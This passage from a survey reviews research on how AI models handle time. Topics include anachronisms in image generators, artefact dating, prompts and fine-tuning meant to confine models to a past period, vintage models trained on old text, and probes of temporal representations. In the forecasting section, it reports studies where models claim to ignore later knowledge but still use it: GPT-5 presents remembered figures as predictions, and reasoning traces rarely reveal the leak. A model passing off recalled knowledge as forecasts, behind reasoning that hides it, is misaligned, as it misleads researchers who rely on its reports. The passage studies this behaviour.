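Image generators make the same kind of mistake in historical scenes. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open generators to make 30,000 pictures from prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". The prompts covered 100 activities that people have done in many periods, such as listening to music, and ten periods from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first.

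GPT-4o first listed modern things that might wrongly appear in a picture made from each prompt, so the test didn't need a fixed list of objects. For a prompt about listening to music in the eighteenth century, one suggestion was audio devices. GPT-4o also wrote a yes-or-no question for each suggestion, such as whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can read pictures then answered the questions, and the majority answer was used.

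By this count, Stable Diffusion 3 put at least one anachronism in over 20% of its nineteenth-century scenes and 25% of its scenes from the 1930s. FLUX.1 did so in 12% to 13% of pictures in each century before the twenty-first, and Stable Diffusion XL in about 5% or fewer. Some prompts produced an anachronism every time. For a prompt about ironing in the seventeenth century, for example, the check found modern ironing equipment in all of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures.

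This method suits the strengths AnachroBench found. The language model does the dating in advance, so the models that read the pictures mostly have to look for a named object. One of these three models, Llama 3.2 11B, is good at seeing objects but poor at judging scenes. The method is weaker for clothing and furnishings, where the models often disagreed, and it misses any anachronism that GPT-4o didn't suggest.

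The majority vote agreed with people's judgements on 75% of a sample of Stable Diffusion 3 pictures. If people found anachronisms in about a fifth of the pictures, roughly what the automatic check found, a checker that never reported an anachronism would do better, agreeing with them 80% of the time. The percentages for each generator are therefore rough estimates.

In *TempViz*, Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher (2026) had people judge five image generators on a wider range of time cues, including seasons, animals' ages and old borders. No generator got more than 75% right in any category, and the lowest score was 15%, for historical maps. None of the automatic judges they tried was reliable enough to replace people.

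### An inserted object and a misread artefact

A golf cart in a photograph from 1905 is a clear error. When a model misreads an artefact, however, the mistake is in its interpretation, and nothing in the picture is out of place. The model has to date the whole object from its style, material and workmanship, even though styles stay in use after their periods end. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) found a related problem in image generators, which tend to confuse medieval architecture with its later revivals.

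Dating a picture even roughly can be difficult. In *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models*, Schneider and Bell (2026) trained simple predictors on features that several image models extract from artworks made between 1401 and 2000. The best predictor was off by 66 years on average. One predictor dated a seventeenth-century Flemish still life more than a century too late, probably because such paintings changed little over a long time. An error of that size would rarely affect the answer in AnachroBench, but it could easily put an Indian manuscript in the wrong period.

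Extra information helped in one experiment and barely helped in another, although the two are not directly comparable. GPT-4o solved most of the hard AnachroBench pairs once a note named the object and gave its date. When Ranjan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL 7B the object's type and material, its score rose only from 40.1% to 40.8%. Those facts did not include a date, and many materials were in use for thousands of years.

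TAB-VLM also measures cultural misreading only indirectly. In four of its six categories, the model has to date, group or order artefacts, and none requires a description, where a model might apply the wrong cultural ideas. A model could choose the right period from a list and still explain a religious image in modern terms.

The artefact's culture may also matter. In a small pilot with 84 Western artefacts, GPT-4o chose the right period 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the Indian ones. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains less about non-Western art, but the Western periods may have been easier to tell apart.

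In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing interpretation by asking nine models to write catalogue entries for 750 museum objects from pictures alone. Each entry gave the object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker. The models got 36% to 50% of individual fields right, but only 2% to 8% of their entries had all five right. One model correctly named Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a dish but listed the dish's culture as European, which matched its style. In 84% of the entries with the right maker, at least one other field was wrong, so a museum that uses such a model needs to check every field separately.

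## Keeping a model inside a past period

A museum that asks a model to identify a dish wants it to use everything it has learned, but some other users need a model to leave most of that out. Historians would like to simulate how people of an earlier time wrote and argued. They could study whether New Woman novels, a genre about independent women, changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century by training one model with those novels and another without them, then comparing what the two write about marriage. Economists want to test forecasting methods on decades of past data without look-ahead bias.

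Both groups can instruct a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date, fine-tune it on old text, or train a new model from scratch on old text alone. An instruction takes almost no effort but leaves the later facts in the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but a model learns more from a few hundred old passages about period style than about what people did not yet know. Only training from scratch can keep later facts out entirely, though in practice some still get in.

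### Instructing a model to ignore later events

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. One prompt told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a chosen year, and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious. The questions covered three kinds of knowledge:

| What the model should ignore | Example | Average success |
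|---|---|---|
| A changed fact (675 questions) | The US president as of 2022 is Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| A new word or meaning (303) | Around 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock, not a video app | 70.0% |
| An effect of a later event (689) | As of 2018, the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

The low score on indirect effects is the most worrying for forecasters. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games, so a model can give the familiar answer without bringing up the event it was supposed to ignore.

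The 19.2% may be too low, however. An answer passed only if it differed from the one the model gave without the instruction, so a model that wrongly said 2020 both times would fail. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer to these questions 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The score for word meanings may be too high, because a reply passed if it moved even slightly closer to the older definition.

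Asai and colleagues also tried to improve the instruction. Before answering, the model wrote one sentence restating its cutoff and another recalling relevant facts with their years. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer for someone living at the cutoff, on questions about indirect effects:

| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With the two recall sentences |
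|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score, perhaps because the longer answer gave it more chances to mention later events. But *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that models trained to reason did much better than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 70% to 72% of the indirect questions, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning can help a model work out what someone would have expected at the time, but it can also lead the model back to what actually happened.

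In a second test, Asai and colleagues used 900 events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They set the cutoff at or before the year of each event and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with the recall sentences. Since "no" was always correct, a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. The test should also include events from before the cutoff, to check that the model still answers "yes" to those.

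### Forecasting outcomes the model may remember

A model can never mention later events and still make a forecast that depends on them, as GPT-5 did when it labelled remembered financial figures as predictions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had outcomes that came before the stated cutoffs of all nine models tested, and 276 had outcomes that came after them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and to give a probability for each outcome.

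They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. If it had worked fully, the models would have done about equally well on both sets of questions, since human forecasters found them about equally hard (scoring 0.232 and 0.243). It removed 91% of the advantage for business questions and 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage.

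Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed most of this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of it did not openly mention later events, yet the advantage remained. In one of the open violations, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing parliamentary votes from after its supposed cutoff.

The three models trained to reason had a larger remaining advantage than the other six, 0.086 compared with 0.064. Li and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models to justify answers they already have. But the three include some of the strongest models in the study, which may have learned more about the outcomes.

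*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a simple way for economists to check their prompts. Its example prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, supplies current figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. It asks the model to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead. The tester then moves the stated date far into the future, keeps everything else the same and runs both versions many times. A model that relies only on the supplied figures and older knowledge should give the same spread of forecasts for both dates.

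None of the tested models passed. In the 2005 version, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 explained its forecast with examples from the 1990s and arrived at 5.0%, which was the actual rate in May 2006. One accurate forecast doesn't prove that the model remembered the rate, since steady quarter-point rises would have led to the same figure. Failing the test doesn't prove memory either, because changing the date in a prompt can alter answers that have nothing to do with time, but a failure is still a good reason not to trust the backtest.

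In the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) looked for traces of later data in what a model recalls. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US economic growth in each quarter and told it not to use data from later quarters. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the amount by which growth differed from professional forecasts. For each percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter, the model's estimate for the current one was 0.16 to 0.27 points higher, although someone with no later data could not have known about the surprise.

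The authors call this preliminary evidence. The link appeared only after they controlled for recent and expected growth, and it was absent when they analysed 1960 to 2024 as a single period that included the pandemic.

Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can't ignore what was unknown on a given day unless it knows when each figure came out. Crane and colleagues also tested this knowledge by asking Claude which monthly figures were available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one of 13 indicators cited a figure that nobody had published yet. Out-of-date answers were even more common. Telling Claude to choose the newer figure whenever it was at least 51% sure made its answers more accurate for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices.

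### Prompting and fine-tuning a model to write like 1914

Historians often care less about one leaked fact than about a whole way of writing and thinking. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens compared all three methods on prose from 1905 to 1914.

They began by giving GPT-4o a paragraph from a book of the period, telling it the year and asking it to continue in the same style. One passage, on photography, ended by introducing the use of "cold light". GPT-4o continued with a paragraph about wildlife and candid photography. The researchers gave the same passage to GPT-1914, a small model (774 million weights) that they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates, which suited the period, but drifted into the temperature for developing them.

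To score many such passages, they trained another model to guess when a text was published. They compared its guesses for the generated passages with its guesses for real ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, this is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and its guessed dates clustered in the twenty-first century. Giving it 20 example passages made the result slightly worse, at 0.350. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. The best result, 0.002, came from a version of GPT-4o mini that the researchers fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages.

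They then tested the models on people. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which was then German, and beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many writers blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question that each passage could answer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these pairs, always holding back the questions used for testing. The fine-tuning cost $29.50 in total.

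When experts judged single answers, they often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). The researchers therefore instead showed a new group of experts four unlabelled answers and asked which one was authentic.

| Source of the answer | Plausible for 1914, judged alone | Chosen as authentic out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |
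| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 48% | 4% |

Experts chose the real passage 83 times and the fine-tuned answer 45 times. They would have chosen the two equally often if the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from real prose. The prompted models sometimes used phrases that showed the text was not from the period, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", and up to 20% of answers contained such a disclaimer.

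### Why the date-guessing judge and the experts disagree

The fine-tuned model's text scored almost the same as real prose with the date-guessing judge, but the experts could often tell them apart. The judge had learned only to predict a date, probably from broad features of style, so a passage in convincing Edwardian prose that gives the modern explanation of beriberi could still get a date near 1910. The measure also compares whole sets of guesses, not individual passages, so an answer that seems too modern can offset one that seems too old.

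GPT-1914's score is further evidence that the judge does not measure anachronism. GPT-1914 had no training text from after 1914, yet it scored slightly worse than a fine-tuned modern model.

The experts also had a different task. Their questions deliberately covered subjects where beliefs had changed, and the model they judged was trained on about 200 examples instead of 2,000. They could use any sign of machine writing, such as a bland tone or a weak argument, so the 56% does not measure anachronism alone either. They never judged GPT-1914, so it is unknown whether they would have found it more authentic than the fine-tuned model. Its clumsier writing might have shown them that it was a machine.

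Fine-tuning is therefore a cheap way to get period style, for example in dialogue for a museum exhibit. It is much riskier for research on what people believed at the time, because the model's weights still encode later beliefs.

### Training a model only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion weights that they believed was the largest so far (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States.

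To keep later text out, Levine and colleagues built a filter that removed whole documents containing anachronistic word sequences. Some later text still got through. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed New Deal laws, though it misdated two of them. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to imperfect filtering. The 13-billion-weight version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

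In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced several leaks of later information in their model, TypewriterLM, to particular documents. The model has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. Yet it could generate text saying that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

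Both facts appear in series that began before 1913. For journals and other serials, the library catalogue can give the year of the first volume, and the filter gave every volume that date. It accepted a report on American mineral resources as a document from 1882, when the series began, although the report mentioned the new Czecho-Slovak republic. It also accepted proceedings of the House of Representatives as a document from 1789, although they mentioned the Civil Rights Act.

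An unusually detailed audit by Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, covers a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Together, the three projects found these ways for later text to get in:

| Source of the leak | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A serial dated by its first volume | The House proceedings, dated 1789 | Luo and colleagues |
| Later additions to an old book | Introductions, footnotes and library stamps | Levine and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
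| A wrong catalogue date | Modern books from an online archive's lending collection | Kocur |
| A work or translation filed under an earlier literary period | Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s | Kocur |
| A modern model used to transcribe scans | Modern facts that the model inserted into old pages | Levine and colleagues |

A stricter filter that removed every document with a late year or a suspicious name would also remove authentic evidence, because genuine old text can look modern. Kocur found a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968, and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914.

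Kocur estimates that later text from one of the two sources still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the collection. The collection is about 23 gigabytes, so this is roughly 9 to 87 megabytes of text, enough for many books. A model needs only a few clear passages to learn about a famous event.

### How post-training brings the present back

A model trained only on old books continues text but does not answer questions reliably. Ordinary post-training would fix that by training the model on modern conversations, but these contain modern facts, phrases and ideas of what an assistant should be like.

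Levine and colleagues started with old material that could easily be turned into questions and answers, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie answer many kinds of request and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the replies. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour more modern. After the process, a smaller version answered in "listicles", the numbered lists common on today's websites.

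Luo and colleagues allowed an answer in their training examples to contain only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected every answer that broke the rule. This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers but doesn't remove every modern influence, because Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a modern model helped select which examples to keep.

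Economists can accept a looser rule, because a modern tone matters little to them if the model has no information about the outcome. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small OpenAI model to filter ordinary post-training examples, keeping only "timeless" ones without real people, events or dates. Most examples passed, because many consist of mathematics, code or formatting exercises. This method would be poor for a historian, because a timeless example can still teach the model a modern way of speaking.

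### Measuring how much later knowledge remains

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. An answer counted if it added a correct, specific detail that was not in the question. The comparison included two other projects, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM, which learned from London texts.

| Model after post-training, where available | Text ends | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
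|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM leaked no later events, but this means little because it could hardly recall earlier ones either. Talkie has the highest leakage rate, but it also recalls far more history. Dividing each model's leakage rate by its recall of earlier events gives about 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. These figures come from only about nine leaked events for talkie and about seven for TypewriterLM, so they can't show which collection is cleaner. The test also covers only well-known events and, as Luo and colleagues note, would miss social attitudes from after 1913.

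Economic tests are hard to interpret because a model can score above chance without remembering anything. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, showed this by asking models whether US growth in a given quarter was above 2%, given only the date. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen strong quarter a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, all of which came after its training text ended. General associations between particular dates and good or bad times could produce such a score.

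The right comparison is therefore with models that were not trained on the answer. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and gave each question to a version whose training text ended too early to contain the outcome. These versions scored 0.48 overall. Seven modern open models scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six of them were clearly better than ChronoGPT even after correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that the modern models memorized which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they memorized individual quarters, because too few years contained both strong and weak quarters.

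Two common checks for look-ahead bias worked poorly. One uses a model's word probabilities to infer whether a document was in its training data, but on Federal Reserve documents the results mostly reflected a document's age and type. The other compares forecast accuracy with and without a model that may contain later information. With 50 quarters of data, the researchers could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 9% to 13%, and the advantages they measured were at most 3.4%. Finding no significant advantage in such a test therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are free of look-ahead bias.

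### The price of a clean model

Old text is scarce, and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A modern model would transcribe the pages more accurately, but it might add modern facts.

The effect on ability is large. Luo and colleagues gave vintage and modern base models two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible way to continue a scene). Random guessing would score about 25% on either.

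| Base model | Weights | Text ends | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 or earlier | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 or earlier | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie is about level with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with an eighth as many weights. Part of the gap between period models and modern ones comes from the tests, which use modern English. When the researchers rewrote some HellaSwag scenes in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. Qwen still scored higher than talkie, which got 52%. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved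 the difference in general knowledge.

More text should help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But a larger collection is harder to audit, and a more capable model is better at recalling any later text that leaks in. For now, small models with yearly cutoffs are more useful to economists as a comparison for detecting memorization than for forecasting.

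A clean model also differs from a typical person of its cutoff year. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century, so the model may be out of date even for 1913. It defined a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "matches" did not mention the kind that light a fire. Luo and colleagues treat these examples as preliminary, since a different prompt might bring out the newer meanings. The training text also mainly represents writers whose books Harvard kept.

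Underwood and colleagues suggest that some anachronism may be unavoidable. There are no authentic conversations between people from 1914 and people from the twenty-first century, so a model that can hold such a conversation must have learned how from something else. They expect that researchers will have to compromise between authenticity and fluency. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who described interpretation as a fusion of the horizons of past and present.

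This is convincing for conversation, but it does not excuse factual leaks, since a model of 1930 can answer a modern user without knowing about the United Nations. Historians can also avoid conversation by using GPT-1914, which has no assistant training and only continues a text. They can give it the opening of a letter or an encyclopedia entry and see what it writes next.

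## Looking for time inside the model

The choice of training text limits what a model can learn about a period. To find out what a model does with the dates it has learned, researchers examine its activations, the internal values it computes. They can easily read dates from these values, but showing that the model uses those dates is much harder.

### Three kinds of evidence

| Method | What the researcher does | What success shows | How it can mislead |
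|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Trains a probe to predict a date from the activations | The activations contain information about the date | The model may not use that information |
| Removing | Sets the output of one part of the model to zero | The model needs that part for the task | The removal may damage everything, or another part may take over |
| Changing | Replaces or adds to the activations and watches the output | That part can determine the answer | The change may act through pathways that ordinary text doesn't use |

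A probe is usually a linear formula. If *h* is the list of activations at the last piece of a name, the probe's estimate is

year = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where the researcher chooses *w* and *b* to fit a set of names with known dates. The test is whether the formula also works on names it was not fitted to.

Researchers who remove part of a model need to test it on a second task for comparison. If the model gets worse at dated facts and equally worse at arithmetic, they have only shown that the part matters in general. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the third method when they made swaps to change a verb's tense.

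### Reading dates from names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names, titles and headlines through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained probes to predict the year of death, release or publication. Their data covered 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; 31,321 songs, films and books released since 1950; and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

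The table gives R² for names the probe was not trained on. R² is the share of the variation in dates that the probe accounts for, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Deaths | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

A high R² still allows large errors when the dates cover 3,000 years. With an R² of 0.835, the typical error is about 41% of the standard deviation of the dates (√0.165). If the dates of death had a standard deviation of 500 years, the typical error would be about 200 years. A probe this accurate could easily place Cleopatra and Carl Sagan in different centuries, but it couldn't reliably tell whether two people's lives overlapped.

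A probe could also produce a timeline that the model does not contain. If the model had only separate features for "eighteenth century", "nineteenth century" and so on, the probe could build a timeline by multiplying each feature by the right number. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole century, decade or year while fitting the probe, then tested it on the missing block. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own predicted date was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for deaths, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The model's activations therefore seem to represent dates in order, although smaller features that cross the boundaries between decades could produce the same result.

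The order is less uniform across types of work. Leaving out one type, such as films, raised the error for works from 0.159 to 0.271.

### Readable dates that have no effect

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe can find a date without the model using it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give a clear example in *Pretty Linear Liars*, which tested birth years in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and read the decade from its probabilities for the next digit. Then they replaced the person's value along a single direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

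They compared directions from an ordinary probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and distributed alignment search, which looks directly for a direction that changes the output.

| Direction | Variation in birth year it accounts for | Squared error after the swap, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 93% | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 75% | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 31% | 6.4 |

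Without any swap, the error was also 13.7. The direction that predicted birth years best therefore had no useful effect on the answer, and the one that predicted them worst had the most. (The 93% is flattering, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same 8,000 people they used to fit the probe.)

The reason lies in how the fitting works. Along each independent direction in the activations, the probe's weight is

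weight = covariance with the year / (variance + *λ*/*n*),

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Take a direction the model uses, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and one it ignores, with a chance covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the useless direction dominates. With the penalty in the table, *λ*/*n* is 10,000/8,000 = 1.25, and the weights become 0.22 and 0.0008.

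Gurnee and Tegmark used such a penalty, but they chose its strength to improve prediction, which does not guarantee that the result affects the output. They looked for further evidence in single neurons. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt that ended "was written in 19" and held this neuron at different values. This changed the most likely next digit for the one song, one film and one book they tried.

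This shows that the neuron can influence a date, at least in one kind of sentence. The removal test, which set the neuron to zero while the model ran on Wikipedia text, is less convincing. Of the ten predictions that worsened most, only two were digits in a year. In one of these, about the *Carry On* films, the probability of the right digit fell by about 60%. Most of the other eight were parts of song or album titles. For a second "time neuron", none of the ten was a date. These neurons may carry information about periods of popular music as much as about years.

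### Attention heads that recall dated facts

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter only for facts that depend on a date, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004.

They began by treating the model as a network of heads, other components and the connections between them. The score of a connection *e* for a fact in year *T* is

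*S*(*e*, *T*) = log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(right answer without *e*).

They kept only the connections that scored above a threshold, which left a small circuit for each fact. They did this for facts about athletes, presidents, chief executives and defence in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for timeless facts such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. Then they looked for heads that appeared in nearly all the dated circuits and none of the timeless ones. They found two in Llama 2 7B and one each in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, and called them temporal heads.

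The next table shows the effect of switching these heads off. The first two columns give the average probability of the right answer, and the third gives a score for general trivia questions.

| Model | Dated facts | Timeless facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

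The damage was specific to dated facts but limited. The models lost 14%, 12% and 27% of their original probability on these facts, so most of their ability to recall them does not depend on the temporal heads alone. Other heads may take over, and Park and colleagues found "backup" heads that appeared in fewer of the dated circuits. The circuits are also incomplete. Those for dated facts in Llama 2 averaged 55 on a scale where 100 means a circuit performs as well as the full model.

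Without the temporal heads, Llama 2 often preferred the right kind of answer from the wrong year, such as an earlier president. This confusion was greatest around years when the office changed hands. The heads still had an effect, though a weaker one, when the prompt used "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004", so they don't respond only to digits.

The researchers then tried the reverse. They recorded one head's output on prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and added it to a prompt that the model got wrong. In their example, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year. One of the two temporal heads corrected the answer more often than any other head in the model. The correct name must already have been in the model's weights, because the added output came from the same model.

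### Where the date meets the name

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, traced the order of these steps using 500 dated facts that Llama 3 8B recalled correctly. They added random noise to either the subject or the date, then restored one activation at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The model retrieved information about the subject in layers 4 to 8, where its activations were almost the same whatever the date. Attention carried the date separately to the end of the prompt, where it affected the choice of answer only in later layers. A wrong-year answer could therefore occur when the model retrieves information about the right subject but then fails to use the date correctly.

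This order does not hold for every model. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran pairs of prompts that were identical except for the year, then copied activations from one to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying them at the subject's name recovered about 1% of the original answer's advantage, while doing so at the end of the prompt recovered 97%. In Llama 2 7B, copying them at the subject's name recovered all of it. They suggest the difference comes from the chat template, because newer templates put several extra tokens before the reply, where the model can gather information about the date.

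Huang and colleagues also found that a signal may not be strongest in the layers where the model depends on it. The date signal peaked in layers 10 to 15. In a version of the model with edited facts, blocking attention to the date in layers 9 to 15 did no harm, but blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the model's score from 74 to 23 on a measure of whether it gave the right answer for each period.

### How models judge the distance between years

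According to the Weber–Fechner law, people tend to notice relative differences more than absolute ones, so an extra candle is more noticeable in a dark room than in a bright one. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat years similarly, with distant years seeming closer together. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, then repeated the test with the word "number" in place of "year".

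They compared the ratings with several formulas. The simplest is the difference between the logarithms of the two years, |log *i* − log *j*|. Another measures each year from a reference point *R* near the present:

- *d* = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*|| if both years are on the same side of *R*
- *d* = |log|*R* − *i*| + log|*R* − *j*|| if they are on opposite sides.

With *R* = 2025, the years 1825 and 1925 are 200 and 100 years away, so the distance between them is log 200 − log 100 = 0.69. The years 1915 and 2015 are also a century apart, but the distance between them is log 110 − log 10 = 2.40.

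| Years | Actual gap | Simple logarithmic distance | Distance with *R* = 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 and 1625 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.22 |
| 1825 and 1925 | 100 | 0.053 | 0.69 |
| 1915 and 2015 | 100 | 0.051 | 2.40 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 0.010 | 4.61 |

The formula behaves oddly near the reference point. It gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of 0, and it can't handle 2025 at all.

The formula with a reference point fitted the year ratings best for six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Its highest R² was 0.63. The comparison with plain numbers suggests that the word "year" changes how most larger models respond. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reference formula fitted better than the simple one on years (0.58 against 0.49) but worse on numbers (0.49 against 0.71). GPT-4o is an exception, since the reference formula fitted its ratings of numbers better than its ratings of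 years.

Li and colleagues set *R* to 2025 in advance. They also estimated it separately by looking for the stretch where models rated neighbouring years least alike, but found a fairly clear point in only five models. It was 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The Llama estimate is 13 years before the end of the model's training text, so this reference point is a poor guide to what the model treats as the present. The estimates may reflect which years the training text covers in most detail.

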